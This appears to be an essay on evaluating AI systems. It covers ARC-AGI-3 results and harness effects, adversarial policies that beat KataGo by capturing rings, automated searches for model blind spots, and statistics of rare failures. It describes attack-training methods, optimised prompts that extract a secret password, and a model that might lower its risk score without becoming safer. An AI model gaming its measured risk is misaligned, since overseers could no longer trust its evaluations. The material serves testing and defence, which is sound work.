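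Within six months, AI systems went from solving almost none of ARC-AGI-3 to solving almost all of it. At launch, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. A system that completed only the first level of every game, at the human pace, would have scored several percent, so these models were mostly failing even the tutorial levels. About a month later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

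The standard column of the next table shows results with the harness ARC Prize uses to compare developers. The adapter column shows results with a harness that also preserves a model's reasoning from one move to the next.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
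| 4 December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| 4 December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| 4 December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize changed the scoring shortly after launch. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) notes that until 14 April the human baseline was the second-best person's performance rather than the median person's, so scores from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable. The change matters little for the overall trend. If the median person needed one and a half times as many moves as the second-best, the new baseline would multiply scores by at most 2.25, apart from the bonus, whereas the best score rose more than a hundredfold.

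### One model, two scores

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra are harder to interpret. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both, from the same private games. With the adapter, Astra also used fewer tokens and cost less to run.

OpenAI had found the same effect in July, when it investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished commercial video games, so the company suspected the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only a record of moves and brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. GPT-5.6 therefore had to work out much of the game again at every turn, and in a long game it lost the record of its earliest moves.

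GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Both runs used the same model on the same games, so the rise can't be explained by the public games being easier or open for anyone to study.

According to OpenAI, the low scores were partly false fails. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly, but that wouldn't show that they couldn't learn games. Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability supports OpenAI's account because it requires success in only one set-up.

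Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, argues instead that the software around the model mattered more than how hard the model reasoned. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. This result also complicates OpenAI's explanation. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra had little private reasoning to retain, so much of its gain probably came from better handling of the game's history.

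Most of the improvement between July and September came from the model. If the harness had supplied most of the ability, a weaker model with the same help should have done nearly as well. GPT-5.6 had the same two kinds of help and reached only 38.3% on easier games, and Astra beat that score on the harder games without the help. The standard score, which compares like with like, rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The often-repeated comparison of 7.8% with 99.9% exaggerates the improvement because the harness changed too.

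Asking for the score of the model alone also makes little sense, because a language model retains nothing between moves unless a program feeds its earlier output back to it. The standard harness does this too, in a more limited way. It is more useful to ask whether the harness supplies knowledge that the system was supposed to discover for itself. Retained reasoning doesn't add such knowledge, because the model produced all of it while playing.

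Some harnesses bring in outside knowledge. Before launch, ARC Prize worked with researchers at Duke University, who designed a harness around three public games. It let the model write code to search its record of past moves. In a variant of a fourth game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, but in another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. Frieder's competition system includes instructions to test guesses with short bursts of moves and to keep files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas. It scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard, partly due to the person who wrote that strategy.

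ARC Prize also took the Duke result as clear evidence that models could perceive the grids well enough. That conclusion is too strong, because a model that can analyse a grid with code may not need to perceive it well. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) has the subtitle *Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3*. If that is right, a low score may reflect difficulty reading thousands of numbers as a picture more than an inability to work out the rules.

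Chollet has accepted general-purpose settings as fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for his test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as saying that different settings for different developers create "a potential parity issue", which he will tolerate if the settings and costs are clear. That seems sensible, since a firm that plans to use Astra in a product that retains Astra's reasoning should care more about the 99.9% score, while someone comparing Astra with Claude needs scores from the same harness.

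### What a beaten test shows

A high score on hidden games is strong evidence that a system can learn new games of that kind in the set-up ARC Prize used. Astra also took fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. But it cost more than people did. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 to $21 a game.

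In 2019 Chollet hoped that a program that matched human scores on ARC could learn a wide range of everyday tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this highly speculative and warned that nobody had yet checked whether scores on the test predicted success at anything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the same concern, that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

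The scores give some support to that concern. Four months after o3 reached 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, it scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, although it ran at medium effort because the stronger settings mostly timed out. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In both cases, anyone who took the high score as a sign of general learning ability would have badly overestimated the model's performance in the next format. Even within the ARC-AGI-1 format, the models that Beger and colleagues tested misapplied rules they had stated correctly.

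The second of those drops was partly an artefact of the test harness. On the public games, GPT-5.6 with its memory restored scored 38%, against OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester. The model still trailed people, but by much less than on the leaderboard, where it scored 7.8% and humans 100%. Test-makers have to rule out a faulty harness before reporting a gap, just as developers have to rule out leaked answers before reporting a success.

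Test-makers are also finding it harder to stay ahead of AI. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 about sixteen months, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months if the adapter scores count. The puzzles also became more demanding for people, going from half a minute each to a game of several minutes that many testers never finish. One would expect both trends if puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI were becoming scarce, at least among coloured grids.

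ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. Most people may find such tasks hard, in which case an AI system's failure will reveal a limit of the system but not the kind of gap Chollet's criterion is about. If ordinary people find the tasks easy and AI systems fail, his criterion will still be unmet. If the systems pass on the first day, one experienced team will have failed to find a gap using one kind of task. That would be only weak evidence that no gap exists in tasks that look nothing like a grid.

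## How are blind spots found in systems that seem to have none?

For years, nobody seems to have noticed a serious flaw in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AI had overtaken the best human players by 2017, after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 and Ke Jie 3–0. KataGo, which anyone can download, appeared in 2019, and both enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and to analyse their games. Then Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program that beat KataGo almost every time, even though that program loses to amateurs.

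### Go in a few rules

In Go, two players, one with black stones and one with white, take turns placing a stone on an empty point where the lines of a 19 × 19 grid cross. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and takes it off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points normally can't be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. The game ends when both players pass in a row. The player who holds more of the board, counting stones and the empty points they surround, wins.

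Much of the skill in Go lies in judging which groups will survive, long before anyone captures them. KataGo learned this by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and estimates the chance of winning, along with a probability for each possible next move. Before it moves, the program uses these outputs to search through ways the game might continue. The amount of search is measured in visits, which are roughly the positions it examines. Without search, KataGo was about as good as one of Europe's hundred best players, and with 4,096 visits a move it was far better than any human.

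### An opponent trained on one victim

Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, with nearly the same method used to train KataGo, except that it played all its games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary Go program assumes that its opponent chooses moves the same way it does, which would have been a bad assumption here.

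The researchers could give KataGo's network any position and read its outputs, but the adversary had no access to the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access. The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game to the full KataGo, so it first played older, weaker versions that KataGo's developers had published. It moved on to a stronger version whenever it won often enough, and later faced versions that searched more.

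The first flaw the adversary exploited was fairly trivial. The adversary got KataGo to pass too early, when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open. The same adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

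The researchers repeated the training against the repaired program, and the adversary found a much more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. The table shows this cyclic adversary's results against KataGo without the passing rule.

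| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour a move on good consumer hardware. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU days (a GPU day is one day's work by one graphics processor), or about 14% of the computation that went into KataGo, which is a lot for a test of one program. The adversary lost to amateurs, which shows that it beat KataGo by exploiting a weakness rather than by being a better Go player.

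### A person learns the trick

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to do the same without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unaffiliated with the researchers. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone, human or machine.

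The method also worked on other programs. The adversary itself won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, partly because it predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. People did much better. Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits a move, and other players used rings to beat several more top programs. A person who understood the idea could adapt it to a new opponent, while the adversary's learned way of playing depended heavily on KataGo.

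### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developers began to train it against the attack in December 2022. They started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits a move. But after another 1,155 GPU days of training against the new networks, the adversary won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, still by capturing rings.

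Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They had reason to hope a defence would work, because a person can explain the danger to a novice and the rules of Go leave an attacker few options.

The test of KataGo's own defence used networks with more than twice as much of the special training. These never lost to the original adversary, but a newly trained adversary still beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that it won 27% of games at 65,536 visits. The team also found a different flaw, the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could capture one in return, although a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the capture. KataGo's developers added examples of both attacks to its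 training. The next adversary made a bigger, longer ring and won 56% of games at 65,536 visits against the May 2024 network.

For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the current adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. With at least a modest amount of search, the final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had already faced. The last adversary, trained against that final version with about a quarter of KataGo's training computation, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Another adversary, which was not trained against the intermediate versions and used less than 5% of KataGo's training computation, won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the repeated training had made KataGo considerably harder to beat.

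The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging groups that fails on large ones. A transformer, the design behind language models, can relate distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch to play Go. At 65,536 visits, it lost 78% of games to an adversary trained further against it. It even lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer.

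| Defence | Visits per move | Wins for a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (Dec 2023) | 512 | 91% (gift attack) |
| Practice from ring positions (Dec 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer result rules out the convolutional network as the only cause, but it doesn't show that the type of network is irrelevant. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, this transformer is just short of superhuman strength at 32,768 visits, so it was already weaker than KataGo. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the convolutional and transformer designs in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. On 24 recorded games from the original attack, the combined network cut what they call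 the attack probability from 70% to 24%. This is a real improvement on old games, but KataGo's special training also looked successful against the old attack until somebody trained a new adversary against it.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the flaw. A program that only plays an opponent with its own strengths and habits has little reason to explore strange positions, and both sides can share a mistaken idea of which groups are safe. All the programs known to have the flaw learned from self-play or probably did, which fits this explanation, but the researchers didn't test a program trained in a different way.

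I find it most telling that people see little difference between the various rings, a fact that the win rates don't show.

They find all of them about equally easy to defend against. The repaired networks handled the kinds of rings they had trained on but misjudged the next kind, so they had learned particular cases of the danger and not the general rule.

### Go in 2026

In August 2026, Ke Jie said on a livestream that he could now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be stupid. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), from the Chinese news account 三言财经, reports that he described researchers who had used a very weak program to beat a strong one, and said that people had then learned to do it too. He said they play chaotic moves, the program follows along, and it gradually collapses, even when it has a head start of nine stones. These details match Pelrine's wins so closely that Ke was probably describing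 the same discovery. His remarks suggest that top players think the flaw can still be exploited, but a livestream is weaker evidence than recorded games against a named version of a program.

A month earlier, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had beaten KataGo 2–1 in Seoul. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called him the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine and others had already beaten it using rings. The Korean journalist 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, more carefully called Shin the first professional to beat it in an official game, with a two-stone handicap.

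The handicap meant that Shin started each game about 18 points ahead. He won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026)

 for the final game. So KataGo made up roughly 14 points in one game and 7 in the other, and outplayed him in both. It also had to move within 20 seconds and could not calculate during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours.

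Shin didn't play strangely either. After losing the first game, he chose an opening that filled much of the board early and then avoided fights, according to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). That is a sensible way to protect a lead. His win suggests that KataGo was about two stones stronger than the best human under those time limits, but it isn't evidence of a blind spot. Pelrine gave KataGo nine stones and won, whereas Shin received two and had to work hard to keep his lead.

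### Why ordinary games never showed the flaw

Strong human Go players and the copies of KataGo that trained it all tried to make good moves, so their games covered only the positions that sensible play reaches. An attack with rings begins with moves that look like mistakes, so another million sensible games would probably not have included one. Shieber's argument about random questions has the same limit, since it covers only the kinds of input that the tester samples.

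The adversary was trained only to beat KataGo, so it reached those positions without anyone having to suspect rings beforehand. In Pfungst's experiments with Clever Hans and the tests using sums in base 9, by contrast, a person first thought of a rival explanation and then designed a test for it. The search also needed unlimited games against an unchanging target and a score that nobody could dispute. Repairing the passing flaw helped too, because an adversary that can already win with an easy trick gains nothing by finding another.

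Older versions of KataGo were useful mainly as practice opponents for adversaries. An adversary trained against an early version did poorly against later ones, and the strongest adversary did poorly against an early version. Different versions had different weaknesses, so a thorough search for blind spots in one model can't replace a search of its successor.

### Letting a model look for failures

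Language models have no final score, so someone has to think of each task and decide whether the answer is right. In an automated search, an AI model called the searcher proposes a task, and the model under test, called the target, attempts it. A judge, which may be another model or an ordinary program, marks the attempt. The searcher then uses the result to choose the next task.

The addition rule that never carries shows how the feedback helps. Suppose the searcher asks for 23 + 34 and gets the right answer, 57. It then asks for 27 + 35 and gets 52 instead of 62. It might guess that the target has trouble with sums above 60, but when it tries 61 + 38, it gets the right answer, 99. It might next guess that the target fails when the units digits add up to more than 9, and try 15 + 15. The answer, 20, supports that guess. After four questions, the searcher has a description of the blind spot,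 which is much more useful to a developer than a list of failed sums.

Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune built a system like this in 2025, called Automated Capability Discovery. The searcher, called the scientist, invents families of tasks and tries to make each one interestingly different from those it already has. The target may be another copy of the same model. They ran the system on models from the GPT, Claude and Llama series, generated thousands of tasks, and sorted them into dozens of areas of strength and weakness. Because the searcher looks for novelty, it produces a rough map of what a model can and can't do, but it may spend relatively little time on any one weakness.

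In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025), Davis Brown and colleagues searched directly for weaknesses in AI models. Their system found hundreds of tasks on which leading models failed systematically, about ten times as many as earlier work had found. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet linked quantum computing too closely with artificial general intelligence, and o3-mini was prone to repeat falsehoods that had appeared several times in the conversation. Few people writing an exam would have thought to test for the quantum computing error. Both models are now old, so these particular failures matter less than the fact that a search could find them.

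The 2026 procedure described earlier, which disguises standard computing problems, is a narrower search of the same kind. It starts with problems whose answers are known, so the marking is more reliable, but the problems are less varied.

### When the judge is wrong

Marking gets harder as the target improves, for a reason that has nothing to do with the difficulty of the tasks. Suppose a judge notices 90% of wrong answers but also rejects 5% of right ones. Out of 1,000 tasks, it would report:

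| Target really fails | Real failures reported | False alarms | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of tasks | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 2% of tasks | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 0.2% of tasks | about 2 | about 50 | 3% |

A judge that works well on a weak model is nearly useless on a strong one. Feedback makes this worse, because a search for reported failures will move towards tasks that the judge marks incorrectly. The Go adversary couldn't have this problem, since the rules of the game determined who had won.

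Lu and colleagues compared their automated marks with people's and found high agreement. That is reassuring about the tasks as a whole, but it is also compatible with the middle row of the table, where a judge like the one above would be right about 95% of the time and most of the failures it reported would still be false.

People can check the reports. With a 2% failure rate there are 67, which would take an expert about 11 hours at ten minutes each. Checking all 1,000 answers to find the failures that the judge missed would take about 167 hours. So the checking may well cost more than the model calls. In Go, by contrast, nearly all the work was computation. In the nine-round arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender.

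Another way to improve the marking is to give the judge information or tools that the target lacks. *AutoBencher*, a system from Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues, lets the model that writes the questions consult sources such as Wikipedia, so that it can set and mark questions it couldn't answer from memory. It found that Gemini Pro knew surprisingly little about the Permian extinction and Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. For tasks in mathematics and coding, the judge can use a computer program to check answers, which is often easier than finding them.

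### What people and machines overlook

People looking for blind spots tend to follow their habits. The interrogators in the Turing tests mostly made small talk, and Go players mostly played good Go. People also get bored and tend to test what they would find difficult themselves. But they are good at recognizing the general pattern behind a failure. Pelrine turned a set of odd games into a method that worked on several programs. After the attack became known, online players found new arrangements of the rings, which KataGo's developers added to its training.

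Automated searchers can continue through thousands of lost games, but they tend to stay close to what already works. Most of the effective attacks that Tseng and colleagues found were variations on the ring. They found the gift attack after deliberately starting from an early version of the adversary that hadn't yet learned to use rings. Some attackers in the arms race also stopped improving, which made the defenders they faced look stronger than they were. An unsuccessful search may therefore only mean that the searcher got stuck.

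A searcher built on the same kind of model as its target may also share its blind spots. Self-play is the extreme case, because the searcher and the target are the same model. KataGo trained by trying to beat copies of itself and never found the rings. Language models are trained on similar text, and there is some evidence that they make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each had picked at random from three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies.

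This matters more for the judge than for the searcher. A searcher can find, by chance, a task that it would fail itself, and a program that marks the answer will still detect the target's failure. But if the judge has the same misconception as the target, it will mark the wrong answer as right, and the search will miss the failure. The earlier experiments in which models marked their own answers had this weakness, as does any search that uses one model as searcher, target and judge.

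The Go adversary shows that a similar design doesn't always lead to a shared blind spot. Its network was much like KataGo's, yet its estimates of who was winning were steadier and less overconfident in the games with rings. It had learned from the results of thousands of those games. A language model that writes test questions usually gets no such training, so its choice of questions depends largely on what it learned from the same kind of text the target was trained on.

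## Can testing show that no blind spot is left?

When a search for blind spots stops finding new ones, there may be none left, or the searchers may have run out of ideas. One failure proves that a blind spot exists, but on a task with unlimited inputs, such as adding whole numbers, passing every test can't prove that there are none, because any finite test leaves infinitely many sums untried. Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about ordinary computer programs in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), writing that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...".

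Dijkstra's remark about testing is slightly too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a later essay on the remark, points out that he allowed for an exception when a program has a finite set of possible inputs, because a tester can try them all. When there are too many to try, a test without failures can still put an upper limit on how often the system fails.

### The rule of three

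Suppose a system fails on a share p of all inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, a formula that Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, apply to aircraft computers. To find a limit with 95% confidence, the tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

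(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

| Questions answered without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

The 95% means that any less reliable system would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through the test without a failure. It doesn't mean that the system has a 95% chance of being this reliable. A tester who wants more confidence gets a weaker limit from the same data. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used 99% intervals, and for models that made no mistakes in a million samples, it could only report a failure rate between zero and 5.3 in a million.

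A system that answers a billion questions a day could stay within a limit of 0.3% and still fail three million times a day. The rule also depends on every answer being marked correctly, but when failures are this rare, a judge's false alarms can easily outnumber them.

### Who chooses the inputs

A program that adds two numbers of up to twenty digits might work correctly except that it drops any carry that has to pass through six or more consecutive columns in which the two digits add up to 9. This happens in about 6 out of every million random sums, so a tester who tries 1,000 random sums has less than a 1% chance of seeing it. That tester can correctly report a failure rate below 0.3%. But the program fails on 9,999,999 + 1, and someone who wants it to fail can enter sums like that every time.

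The limit therefore applies only to inputs chosen the way the tester chose them. An opponent chooses differently, as the program that trapped KataGo with rings did, and ordinary users may too. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) wrote that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly between sites, and that nobody knew how to calculate a program's reliability in one setting from tests in another.

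For a language model, it is hard even to define a random input. Testers can reasonably start by sampling questions that people have asked before, but that sample doesn't cover the new uses people find after the model's release.

### A million years of testing

Engineers faced the same statistical problem decades ago, when they began to rely on computers to fly airliners. A common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini thought this reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years.

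Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to confirm that a computer has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would average about 10 billion hours between failures.

| Copies tested at the same time | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

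One failure would be far too few to estimate the rate well. By the rule of three, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is within the limit, the system would have to run without failure for three times the average time between failures at that limit.

Repairing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli looked at a program whose failure rate fell roughly fourfold with each repair. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and the last alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Frequent faults appear first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and removing them helps less. Littlewood and Strigini describe a project in which nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error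 only once in 5,000 years of running.

A repair can also introduce a new fault, so evidence from before the repair doesn't fully apply to the repaired system. This is probably a bigger problem for language models than for ordinary programs, because further training can alter weights that the model uses for many other tasks, while a programmer can change one line and leave the rest alone.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone should expect who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their model of complete ignorance, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

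t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of another t₀ hours without failure is then one half, and the chance of ten times as long is 1 in 11. Someone who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first watch the system run that long without failing, unless they had strong reasons to trust it before testing. A developer's record is a weak reason for such trust. If all five of a developer's earlier products succeeded, a similar calculation gives the sixth a 6 in 7 chance of success, assuming it resembles the others.

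Language models can be tested faster than flight computers, because testers can run thousands of copies at once and don't have to wait for real questions to arrive. If each question cost one cent to ask and mark, the 3 million questions needed for a limit of one in a million would cost $30,000, which a large developer can easily afford. The 3 billion needed for one in a billion would cost $30 million. But many models now do tasks that would take a person a day or more. If each task cost $10 to run and mark, even the limit of one in a million would cost $30 million.

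### Estimating what two searches missed

A developer can't tell from a failure rate how many blind spots remain. Two independent searches can give a rough estimate, using the method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose one team finds 20 blind spots and another finds 15, and 10 of them are the same. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, or half. If it also found half of all the blind spots there are, its 15 must be half of the total, so the estimate is

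20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Between them the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25, which leaves an estimated 5 that nobody has found.

This assumes that every blind spot is equally easy to find, but in practice some are harder to find than others. Suppose a model has 100 blind spots. Each team has an 80% chance of finding any of the 20 obvious ones, but only a 5% chance of finding any of the 80 obscure ones. On average, each team will find 20 blind spots, 16 obvious and 4 obscure. The teams will have about 13 in common, nearly all of them obvious. The estimate is then 20 × 20 / 13, or about 31, when the true number is 100. It is too low because both teams found most of the obvious blind spots, and the formula gives a lower total when the overlap is larger.

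Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar effect among programs. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write the same program, hoping that the versions will fail on different inputs. But some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. This happens even if the teams never communicate, because the difficulty is in the problem itself. Searchers built on similar language models would also have similar habits, which would make shared failures even more likely.

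The estimate can also be too high if the teams deliberately search different areas, because their findings will then overlap little. The teams also have to agree on what counts as the same blind spot. Most of the attacks on KataGo were variations on one ring, and counting them as one weakness or ten changes the estimate a great deal. Still, when two teams search the same areas in their own ways, the estimate is usually too low, so it is best read as a rough minimum.

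*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) assumes that the number of known kinds of failure grows only with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. For example, if 100 failures revealed ten kinds and 1,000 revealed twenty, it would take 10,000 to reveal thirty. The assumption fits experience with ordinary software, where the faults that remain are those that rarely cause failures.

### Predicting failures too rare to see

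If a failure is too rare to appear in a test, a tester may still be able to estimate how likely it is from the questions that were tested. A language model picks its words partly at random, so each question has some probability of a bad answer, even if the tester saw a good one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to predict failures among far more questions than they had tested.

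They studied requests for instructions on making dangerous substances, and a failure was an answer that gave the instructions away. For each request, they measured the probability p of such an answer and converted it to a score, −ln(−ln p). They found that the highest scores rose roughly in a straight line each time the number of requests multiplied by the same factor. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it. In this made-up example, the scores lie exactly on a line:

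| Number of requests | Highest probability of a bad answer to any one of them |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no failures. But if the pattern holds, a set of 100,000 requests will include one that gets a bad answer one time in ten.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across a wider set of tests, 72% of their forecasts of the single highest probability were that close, and 34% were underestimates. A tenfold error is tolerable for deciding whether a risk is nearer to one in a million or one in a hundred, but far too large for certifying that a system meets a precise limit.

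The method assumes that the test requests come from the same source as later requests. Even then, it can fail if a rare kind of request is missing from the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, built a game in which a model must keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that a computer had optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while 891 later prompts usually contained at least one. When the test contained none, the line described only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast was much too low.

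Schwarzer and Niekum also used the forecast to predict how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word when given real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. With a blind spot, a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, and they argue that no forecasting method can fix the underestimate in such cases.

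They suggest training the model itself so that its worst failures become easier to predict. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60. But they warn that a model might lower its risk score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its reply. They therefore recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

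Another approach is to search for failures and then correct the results for that search. Kim and colleagues used templates for school mathematics problems, each with about 100,000 versions, and found that a model's failures often had one thing in common. On one template, OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b made 82% of its errors when the fraction was 2/7. In one answer it calculated 84 × 2/7 as 12 instead of 24.

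The program learns which values cause failures and tests those more often. If it tests 2/7 twenty times as often as random testing would, it counts each failure there as a twentieth of a failure. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer samples than random testing for an equally precise estimate, though the saving was usually much smaller. On another template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math 0.061%, so an ordinary test of a few hundred questions would probably have found no failures in either model.

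The same correction works when researchers alter the model instead of the questions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from a version of a model that researchers have pushed towards harmful answers, then reweighting the results to fit the original model. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would most likely contain no harmful answers.

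These methods still need to find some failures. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), searches for inputs that trigger the rarest outputs often find none, and the estimate then drops to zero. A developer could easily mistake that zero for evidence that the model never produces those outputs.

The estimates are also hard to check, because confirming a rate of one in a billion would take the enormous test that the method was meant to avoid. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) extrapolates from versions of a model that fail more often. One direct check in that paper took 100,000 samples and found 8 failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that its estimates closely agreed with direct sampling where it had both, but it does not claim accuracy for rarer failures.

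### What the evaluator can tell apart

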